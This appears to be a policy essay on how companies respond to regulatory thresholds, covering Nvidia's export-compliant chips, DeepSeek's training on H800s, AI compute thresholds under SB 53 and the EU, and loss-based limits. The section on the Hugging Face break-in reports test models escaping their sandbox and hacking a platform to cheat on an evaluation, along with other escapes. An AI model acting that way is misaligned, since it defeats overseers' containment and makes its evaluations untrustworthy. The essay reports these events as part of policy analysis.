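Nvidia's A100 scored about 5,000 and had an interconnect speed of 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions of the 2022 rule. Within weeks Nvidia was offering customers in China the A800, a version with the interconnect cut to 400 GB/s. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Its score was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia had cut its interconnect from 900 to 400 GB/s.

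Both chips are closer to the limit of 600 GB/s than their 400 GB/s suggests, because the limit covered all of a chip's connections except those to memory. The H800's link to the rest of the server adds as much as 128 GB/s, which brings its total to about 530 GB/s.

Nvidia did not lower the H800's processing score because customers would have lost far more from a cut there. Getting the score under 4,800 would have required removing about 70 percent of the chip's counted processing power.

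### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In an unusually detailed account, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) attribute the chips' slower interconnect to "regulatory compliance" and describe several adjustments DeepSeek made to work with the chips.

DeepSeek gave each server of eight chips eight fast network cards, which partly made up for slower links inside the server. During training it avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single calculations among several chips, which must then exchange data constantly. It also scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

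Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them. If the eight sat on eight different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network between servers eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four servers and let the chips inside each server pass it along. Handling this traffic took up to 20 of the 132 computing units on each H800, so as much as 15 percent of them moved data instead of training the model.

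Some of these choices would have made sense on an H100 too. The restriction to four servers addresses the network between servers, which the 2022 limit on chips did not slow down. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls tensor parallelism "costly" and says careful use of memory made it unnecessary, without mentioning the interconnect. No one has published a matching run on H100s, so how much the export limit hindered DeepSeek is unknown. DeepSeek's account does show that a capable engineering team could train a leading model of its time on chips with less than half the H100's interconnect speed.

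The limits also affected how many chips DeepSeek used. Its network design could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

### The H20 and the RTX 4090D

The Bureau's 2023 rule dropped the interconnect condition, so it covered the A800 and H800 despite their slow links. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China chips around that condition.

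The Bureau announced the new rule on 17 October 2023. By 9 November, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had samples of three replacements, the H20, L20 and L2, and was "perfectly straddling the line". They expected mass production within a month, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) later placed mass production of the H20 in the second quarter of 2024.

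Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold.

| Chip | Based on | What Nvidia cut | Original | China version | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Interconnect, GB/s | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| H800 | H100 | Interconnect, GB/s | 900 | 400 | 600 |
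| H20 | H100 | TPP | About 15,800 | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| H20 | H100 | Performance density | About 19 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | TPP | About 5,300 | About 4,700 | 4,800 |

The RTX 4090D is a gaming card, so its limit was 4,800. Nvidia cut its processing cores by 11 percent, from 16,384 to 14,592, just enough to bring the card under the limit.

As a side effect, the density limit rewards a manufacturer for using more silicon than the performance requires, much as Japan's fuel-economy standard rewarded weight. A data-centre chip that scores 2,368 needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. If it scored 2,400, the density limit would fall to 1.6 and the chip would need more than 1,500. The H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but has only 15 percent of its counted processing power. Nvidia had a practical reason to do this even without the density limit,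 because disabling parts of an existing chip is quicker than designing a smaller one. That probably explains how it had samples within about three weeks.

### Less processing power, more memory

Nvidia mainly reduced the H20's performance on the operations that the export rule counted. The chip has 41 percent fewer cores than the H100 but 85 percent less total processing performance (TPP), so each core performs the counted operations at about a quarter of the rate of an H100 core. The H20 was only 28 percent slower than the H100 on the general benchmark that Wccftech cites.

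The interconnect speed returned to 900 GB/s once the Bureau stopped limiting it, which is strong evidence that the rule caused the earlier cut. Similarly, the clustering of Japanese cars at weight thresholds was convincing evidence of a regulatory effect because the clusters moved when the thresholds did.

The 2023 rule did not limit memory either. The H20 has 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the usual H100. Its memory speed is 4.0 terabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. Nvidia rates the H200 at 4.8 terabytes per second, 1.4 times the H100's speed, which puts the H100 at about 3.4. Per unit of the processing power that the rule counts, the H20 therefore has about eight times the H100's memory speed.

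Memory speed matters most when a model answers users, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. An ordinary model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much about 57 times a second and the H100 about 49 times, so those are also their maximum speeds in tokens per second for a single user. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* similarly reports a 20 percent higher peak rate of tokens per second for the H20.

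The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them and processing power becomes the bottleneck. Training also depends heavily on processing power, and it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100. Buyers could make up some of the difference by buying more chips. *The H20 Problem*, by IFP, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, counted more than 1.3 million H20s awaiting export in 2025, worth over $16 billion. Together they would have had the counted processing power of about 195,000 H100s. IFP adds that Tencent had put H20s into a computing centre used for training a large model, which very probably violated a separate American restriction on supercomputers.

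### From the H20 to the H200

American officials stopped H20 sales in April 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China*, which cites Reuters, Nvidia planned to release a version with less memory by July because the new restrictions also covered memory. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed the halt three months after imposing it. Nvidia could then sell the original H20 again.

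In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took a different approach, allowing case-by-case approval of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both limits without changes, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of about 4,800 GB/s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

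The conditions leave little room for another chip designed for China. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, an independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. Sales to China may not exceed half of the same product's sales to American customers, so a chip that Nvidia sold only in China would have a quota of zero. The quota also gives Nvidia a small reason to sell more H200s in the United States, because every two sold there let it seek approval to export one more.

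An American official told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Beijing was partly responsible, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) described the first deliveries in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval.

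The newest limit applies to data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. The rule adds together data centres that operate as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two buildings, just as the density limit stops a manufacturer from splitting a chip. The law firm already suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. It's too early to know whether operators will build clusters of about 750 H200s, just under the limit.

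### Chip limits compared with compute thresholds

Nvidia could design chips so close to the export limits because it knew each chip's score before selling it. The Bureau bases the score on the highest performance the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. A developer is seldom as certain of a model's final compute count.

A chip maker can also spread the cost of a redesign over many sales. If adapting the H20 had cost $100 million, that would have been about $77 for each of the 1.3 million chips awaiting export, which sold for about $12,000 apiece. A developer that restructures a training run to stay under a threshold must recover the cost from a single model.

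The money at stake differs even more. Nvidia stood to lose most of its data-centre sales in China if its chips exceeded the higher limits. Even if only half of the $16 billion in pending H20 orders was profit, that is 320 times the $25 million compliance cost in the earlier threshold example. A developer has much less reason to redesign anything to avoid a reporting duty, and California's law doesn't stop a company from selling a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

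DeepSeek wanted more and better chips and had to work with what it could get, whereas a developer near a compute threshold can buy the chips but has a legal reason to use less compute. DeepSeek's engineering supports the view that developers can partly replace one input with others when they have to, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so to avoid paperwork.

Nvidia's choice of 2,368 for the H20 is more relevant to that question. Nvidia stayed below 2,400 even though reaching it would have required only advance notice to the Bureau, not a licence. But the notice gave officials time to assess the risk and block the sale, a serious threat to a supplier with billions of dollars of orders. A developer that files a safety report in California does not face that risk.

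## Whether developers have changed their training runs

The equivalent of Nvidia's redesigned chips would be AI training runs clustering just below 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP only after the laws appeared. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of training runs before and after the laws, and the available data could not support a reliable one.

### Too few models and rough estimates

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, with estimates of training compute for many of them. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, and only a handful of its estimates were above 10^26. These counts combine models just above each threshold with models far above it, so they don't show whether developers avoided the range just above.

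Even with exact figures for 30 models, researchers could detect only a strong response. Suppose developers had planned 30 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier threshold model, a compliance cost of 1 percent of the compute bill holds back developers who planned to exceed the threshold by up to 10 percent. That would remove about one of the 30 models, but the range just above the threshold would be empty by chance 28 percent of the time even if no developer responded. A compliance cost of 25 percent of the bill would remove about five models and leave a wider gap, which would appear by chance only 0.3 percent of the time.

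Exact compute figures are rarely available because most leading developers keep them secret. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess, inferred from Anthropic's overall compute supply, that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP.

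Guesses like these can be badly wrong. Vladimir Nesov, writing on the forum LessWrong, had put the first training run of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic reported lower figures in December 2026, Nesov revised the guess to half as many chips, doing 16-bit instead of 8-bit operations. A chip normally performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second, so the estimate falls fourfold, to roughly 7.5 × 10^25, which moves the model from above the California threshold to below it. Even a twofold error would be enough to hide a gap, because a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP could then appear in a database anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25.

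There is also almost no period before the thresholds to use for comparison. Hardly any model had reached 10^25 FLOP when EU negotiators settled on that figure in 2023, and none was known to have reached 10^26 when President Biden signed his executive order that October. Ito and Sallee could observe how the weights of Japanese cars shifted when the government changed the weight steps. The closest equivalent for AI is the period between January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order, and January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. No 10^26 threshold applied in the United States during that time, so a developer that had been keeping its training runs below the threshold could have exceeded it.

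In March 2025 Willison (2025) quoted a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had told that its new Sonnet 3.7 model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, and $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25. Sonnet 3.7 was therefore probably far below the threshold. Much of its training must have taken place while the executive order was still in force, but a company trying to avoid a notification duty would have had no reason to stop at about a fifth of the threshold.

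Even a clear drop in large training runs after a law took effect could have other causes, such as better training methods, the shift to reinforcement learning or a shortage of chips.

### No known case of avoidance

No developer is publicly known to have shrunk, withheld or recounted a training run because of a compute threshold. Two companies changed their plans in 2026, but they did so because of what the models could do and how fast they were improving, not because of the number of operations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that OpenAI paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Nesov notes that Anthropic delayed a large pretraining run to January 2027, one of the voluntary steps its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described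 for slowing the development of frontier AI.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that avoidance doesn't happen. Staying below a threshold is legal, so it produces no enforcement record. SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks or violations, but an employee who saw a manager trim a planned run from 1.05 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 operations would have no violation to report. The law covers a developer that has begun a run of more than 10^26 operations, even if it stops early, so a developer that wants to avoid the law has to shrink the run before training starts. Its logs would then show an ordinary run that ended just under the threshold, and only planning documents would show that the company had wanted a larger one.

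Changes in how developers count compute would be even harder to notice. Nesov suspects that Anthropic partly trained Opus 4.8 on the outputs of its larger model, Mythos. If so, whether Opus 4.8 exceeds 10^26 may depend on whether Mythos's compute counts.

SB 53 could also affect the precision developers train in. It counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to the National Law Review, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. On Nvidia's new Rubin chips, 8-bit operations run 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, according to Nesov, rather than the usual two. A developer well below the threshold would use 8-bit operations if the model's quality allowed it. One near the threshold might prefer 16-bit operations, which are slower but give more precision for each operation counted. That would be a distortion, because the developer would spend more on hardware to stay under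 the threshold. But 16-bit training was already common before any of these laws, so using it doesn't show that a developer is trying to avoid them.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The best new evidence is Kaplan's statement on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed under 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who works on the safety of larger models, described the policy consequences the same day.

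According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that some of this year's Claude models took much less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. McCandlish argued that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders had assumed, and that progress could speed up without larger training runs as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. McCandlish therefore thought regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single runs. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

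The word "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 operations in training. On that reading, the models below the threshold are earlier Opus versions, such as 4.5 to 4.8, and smaller models.

The figures could in principle reflect avoidance, but AI models trained with much less than 10^26 operations don't fit that explanation. A developer can escape California's duties by staying below that number, and in the threshold model, a developer that wants to do so stops just short of it.

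Anthropic would also gain little by keeping most of its models under SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Once a developer with more than $500 million in revenue has trained one model over the threshold, it has to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. If Mythos or Fable exceeded the threshold, keeping Opus 4.8 under it would spare Anthropic little more than the law's paperwork for Opus 4.8.

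Developers' ordinary commercial incentive to use less compute is also large enough to explain reductions without regulatory avoidance. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, made this argument in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Ball contrasted compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which depends on a bank's size. Banks want to grow, so a size threshold works against something they want. Compute is a cost, which companies try to reduce with or without a law. A compute threshold must therefore "swim against the current of AI development," Ball wrote, and it adds to the incentive to use less compute. Ball's examples of greater efficiency included a training method called Sophia, said to cut compute use by as much as 10 percent, and an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

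Suppose a developer plans to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations and finds a way to use 10 percent fewer. At the prices above, it saves about $15 million in computing costs. If crossing the threshold would have cost it $1 million, staying below adds less than a tenth to those savings. The developer would have adopted the method anyway, but an outsider who saw only the final count, 9.9 × 10^25, might suspect it of avoiding the law.

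The evidence since 2024 supports only part of Ball's prediction. Developers have become much more efficient, as he expected, but the compute used for the largest models has kept growing. Ball also expected that a threshold left at 10^26 would eventually bring much of the AI industry under government oversight, because compute gets cheaper. Anthropic's figures are evidence against this, since they show that a leading developer can advance the frontier while staying below the threshold. Ball made his argument before joining OpenAI, whose models the thresholds are meant to cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes the move and lists him among its advisers.

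Efficiency better explains Anthropic's figures, but they come from one company and describe its models rather than its decisions. A company could also be efficient in general and still trim a particular run. Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish was addressing that possibility.

### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

Anthropic's position on the law is further evidence against avoidance. When the company supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, so a larger share of its models probably falls between 10^25 and 10^26. If Anthropic had designed its models to stay under 10^26, the change it recommends would undo that work.

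However, a company risks little by supporting a proposal that is unlikely to pass, and it can favour a rule for commercial reasons. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a version of this point on 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said that a 10^25 threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. He said it would therefore burden smaller firms and independent developers with rules meant for more advanced systems, while richer companies could absorb the cost more easily.

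Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the first half of that argument. If several models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations to train, their training compute was less than ten times a 10^25 threshold. The 10^27 figure may be right for the largest models, such as Mythos, but smaller models are also at the frontier.

The second half is sound economics. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on a smaller budget, as the earlier threshold formula shows. At $2 an hour for each chip, a run at the threshold costs about $14 million if the threshold is 10^25 and $140 million if it is 10^26. The last two columns of the table show how far above the threshold a developer's planned run must be before crossing is cheaper than staying at the threshold and making up the capability in other ways.

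| Threshold | Compute bill at the threshold | If crossing costs $1 million | If crossing costs $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 8 percent | 42 percent |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 27 percent | 134 percent |

Lowering the threshold would cover models that the law now leaves out, but it would also give more developers a reason to stop just below the line. Sacks worries about the burden on small firms. Regulators have reason to worry too, because developers who stopped below the new line would avoid the rules while building nearly the same models.

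Two features would reduce the problem. First, IT之家 describes Anthropic's proposal as covering large developers, and if that means something like California's $500 million revenue test, most of the firms Sacks has in mind would be exempt. A company with that much revenue is also unlikely to redesign a $14 million run to save $1 million, since it will probably train a larger model soon. Second, developers that sell models in Europe already have duties under the EU's presumption at 10^25, so a matching American rule would add less than the full cost. Developers that stay out of Europe would bear more of it.

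The $1 million figure is only an illustration, and newer proposals could make compliance much more expensive. In August 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune that OpenAI had described "substantial engineering work" and "great cost and delays to frontier research" in securing its own testing and training. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, doubted that competitors could absorb such costs as easily. If legislators required those safeguards of every developer above a threshold, the right-hand column of the table would be more relevant than the middle one.

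### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, through a security vulnerability. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, names one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

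According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered a reporting duty under SB 53. The accounts differ on why.

McCandlish said the incident fell outside the law because the law relies only on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. That would be true if the OpenAI models had taken fewer operations to train. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so the statement is weak evidence of how much compute OpenAI used.

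In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The request suggests a different gap, that the law failed to apply because the models were still being tested. But SB 53 doesn't limit incident reports to released models. It also requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, which would make little sense if unreleased models were exempt.

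The legal definition of a reportable incident explains more. Under SB 53, losing control of a frontier model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Quiroz-Gutierrez similarly describes the duty as arising when a loss of control leads to injuries or damages. The break-in apparently injured nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the conduct shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could try to apply that clause to models that escaped in order to cheat. The state did not apply it, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state thought the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

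That phrase could refer to compute or to harm. But the injury requirement excludes the break-in regardless of how much compute the models took or what stage they had reached. The compute threshold may have excluded it too, but confirming that would require OpenAI's training records. Being in testing probably made no difference by itself. So lowering the threshold to 10^25, which McCandlish recommends partly because of this incident, would not have made the break-in reportable. OpenAI's proposal would have, because it defines an incident by the break-in rather than by injury.

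The gaps came from decisions in the legislature. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists changes that the sponsors of SB 53 made to address opposition. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier and broader SB 1047. Companies that want to escape a rule can also try to change it before it passes, without changing any training run, and lobbying leaves a much better public record than changes to training runs do.

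In SB 53, the California legislature found that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation (ETO AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Missing models and gaming rules

A rule misses a model when the model falls outside it for reasons unrelated to the rule. A developer games a rule when it changes what it does to keep a model outside the rule. The Hugging Face break-in was a miss, because OpenAI hadn't foreseen it and so didn't train its models or run its tests in a particular way to avoid reporting it. The French companies that left an employee or two off their tax returns gamed a rule.

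A powerful model may go without oversight because it falls outside a rule by accident or because its developer steered around the rule. The two cases are easy to confuse because the result is the same, but they call for different remedies. If models fall outside by accident, legislators can redraw the rule and expect it to work, at least for a time. If developers are steering around the rule, they can do the same with a new threshold, so regulators also need power to examine plans and records, or to designate a model that falls just short of the threshold, as the EU can.

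A fixed compute threshold will miss increasingly capable models each year, even if no developer games it. If the compute needed for a given capability has been falling 2.7-fold to sixfold a year, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in December 2026 would have needed between about 2 × 10^27 and 2.6 × 10^28 with the methods of October 2023. The executive order issued that month also set its threshold at 10^26, but that threshold covered much weaker models then than it does now. Lowering it to 10^25 would offset 15 to 28 months of progress, and 37 months have passed since the order.

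backslashN sees the same problem in proposals for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon fit in clusters too small for inspectors to watch. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. By Nesov's guess, the first version of Fable took about 3 × 10^26 operations and a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10^26 to match it, which is not a small run.

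The break-in also shows that a miss can have causes other than ignorance about the model. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

California is now trying to address cases its rules miss. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations for standards that would apply to all AI companies, independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, broader incident reporting, and the power to order a model shut down. It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. *Trust but Verify* also treats which companies to cover as an open question for the state, and calls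 for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents.

These changes would make the rules harder to avoid, but would also give developers more reason to avoid them wherever a threshold still decides who must comply. California's current duties are mostly disclosure, so the absence of known gaming under SB 53 is weak evidence of what developers would do if crossing a threshold brought outside testing, research delays and a possible shutdown. American banks had less reason to avoid the $10 billion threshold once it carried fewer duties, and adding duties would probably give AI developers more reason to stay below theirs.

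## What happens when a rule is tied to something else

Regulators who doubt that training compute is the right basis for a rule could count more of the compute, base the rule on the company instead of the model, or measure what the model has learned. Each option would still give developers a reason to change what they do, and some of those changes would do more harm than trimming a training run.

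### Counting more of the compute

Casper and colleagues want developers to count every operation a project uses, including abandoned training runs and the training of teacher models for distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favours a narrower count that leaves out repeated computations and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues expect that developers would respond to such a rule by moving as much work as possible into the exempt activities.

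Their example is DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million directly on developing the model, but that figure left out the cost of developing R1, a stronger DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. DeepSeek had no threshold to avoid, but a developer near one could deliberately do the same to stay under it.

A full count includes the compute used to train a company's own teacher model, which can push the student model over a regulatory threshold. A student trained with 10^25 FLOP by a teacher that took 10^26 counts as 10^25 under the narrow method and 1.1 × 10^26 under the full one. The developer could get back under the threshold by using a free, downloadable model as the teacher instead, because Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind open resources. They reason that outsiders can seldom find out how much compute went into an open model, and that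 its abilities are already available to everybody.

That exemption creates another loophole, since a company could release a half-finished model openly and then continue training it. Casper and colleagues suggest counting any model the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Waiting that long would put the company at a disadvantage. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold to sixfold a year, the company could train an equally good starting model six months later with 1.6 to 2.4 times less compute, and its rivals would have had the released model for free.

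Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting the count under President Biden's executive order instead of widening it, so that fine-tuning would count only once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. This adds a second notch. A developer that pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations could fine-tune it with another 14.9 percent and still report 9 × 10^25. At 15.1 percent, the reported figure would jump to 1.04 × 10^26, above the threshold. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting fine-tuning from the first operation.

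They also suggest that regulators allow for compute savings of up to tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. If regulators did this by multiplying the compute of every distilled model by ten, a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover a distilled model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 but not an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10^25. The best distilled language models in their survey saved about 60 percent of the compute, so the distilled model would be about as capable as an ordinary one trained with 2.8 × 10^25. The developer would therefore have a reason to train the ordinary model, which would use eight times as much compute and be more capable, because it would bring fewer duties.

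Casper and colleagues would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and apply the duties to a developer that crosses either. Generating text with a model is cheap but takes a lot of computation. If a developer stays under the compute threshold by buying human-written text, which is expensive but takes no computation, it moves closer to the cost threshold. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a developer could avoid it by staying under either threshold. At $2 an hour for each chip, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, but a developer that negotiated a price of $1.40 would have paid $98 million and stayed outside the bill.

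Even the stricter version does not count human labour, because Casper and colleagues exclude it from their definition of development. If a company hired more engineers to make up for a smaller training run, the extra labour would change neither count.

### Rules that apply to the company

A rule can also depend on a company's size, as SB 53's $500 million revenue test does. Developers have little reason to hold down their revenue, because they would lose the profit on the sales they turned away. For example, a company that keeps half of each extra dollar of sales and would pay $1 million to comply would give up at most $2 million of sales to stay under the threshold. Moving a payment from December to January costs less, but it only postpones the duties by a year if the company is growing.

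A revenue test is weak because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing could train a very capable model without reaching any revenue threshold. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing and had no customers.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that rules for frontier AI should apply to companies instead of individual models, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. A spending trigger would remove the kind of distortion Averch and Johnson described, which requires one input that the rule counts and another that it doesn't. In the threshold model, a developer that holds its compute at 100 and wants a capability of 130 spends 269 in total instead of 260. A trigger based on total spending would make this evasion pointless, because substituting other inputs for compute raises that total.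 The developer could get under the threshold only by doing less research or by describing some of it as something else.

The main problem is that companies can relabel their AI research. A carmaker may spend billions on research without training any frontier model, so the rule has to define AI research, and a company can argue that a team improving a chatbot is doing product engineering. Financial auditors already check research spending in company accounts, but they have no experience of deciding what counts as AI research.

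Company-level rules help with closely related models. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have several versions of a model that differ only by a little fine-tuning, and that applying the same duties to each is often impractical. They suggest regulators consider developers or families of models instead.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 the discussion turned to pretraining loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that both men signed a letter asking for a way to slow frontier AI development if needed, so they shared that aim but disagreed about the measure.

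A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a better model has a lower loss. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, so the loss is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

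OpenAI kept a fixed set of text from its own codebase out of training and measured its models' loss on it. Cotra and colleagues calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

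A loss limit would fix the biggest weakness of a compute threshold. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model and stay under a compute threshold, but the same method lowers the loss and brings the developer closer to a loss limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better measure than compute because gains in compute efficiency account for much of the recent acceleration. Developers can also track the loss while a model trains, so they could see a limit approaching and stop just short of it.

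### Why a loss limit has the Averch-Johnson problem

Loss measures the result of pretraining, but developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which leaves the loss unchanged. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can make it look worse than it is, and a limit on it could push research towards reinforcement learning.

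The last objection has the same form as Averch and Johnson's argument. In their model, the regulator tied profit to one of the utility's two inputs, and the utility changed the mix. A loss limit restricts one of two stages of training, so the developer puts more into the other. Suppose that capability is √(PR), where P is spending on pretraining and R is spending on reinforcement learning, and that a developer reaches the loss limit when P is 100. To reach a capability of 200, the developer would normally spend 200 on each stage. Under the limit it has to spend 400 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 500 instead of 400. For a capability of 300, it has to spend 900 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1,000 instead of 600.

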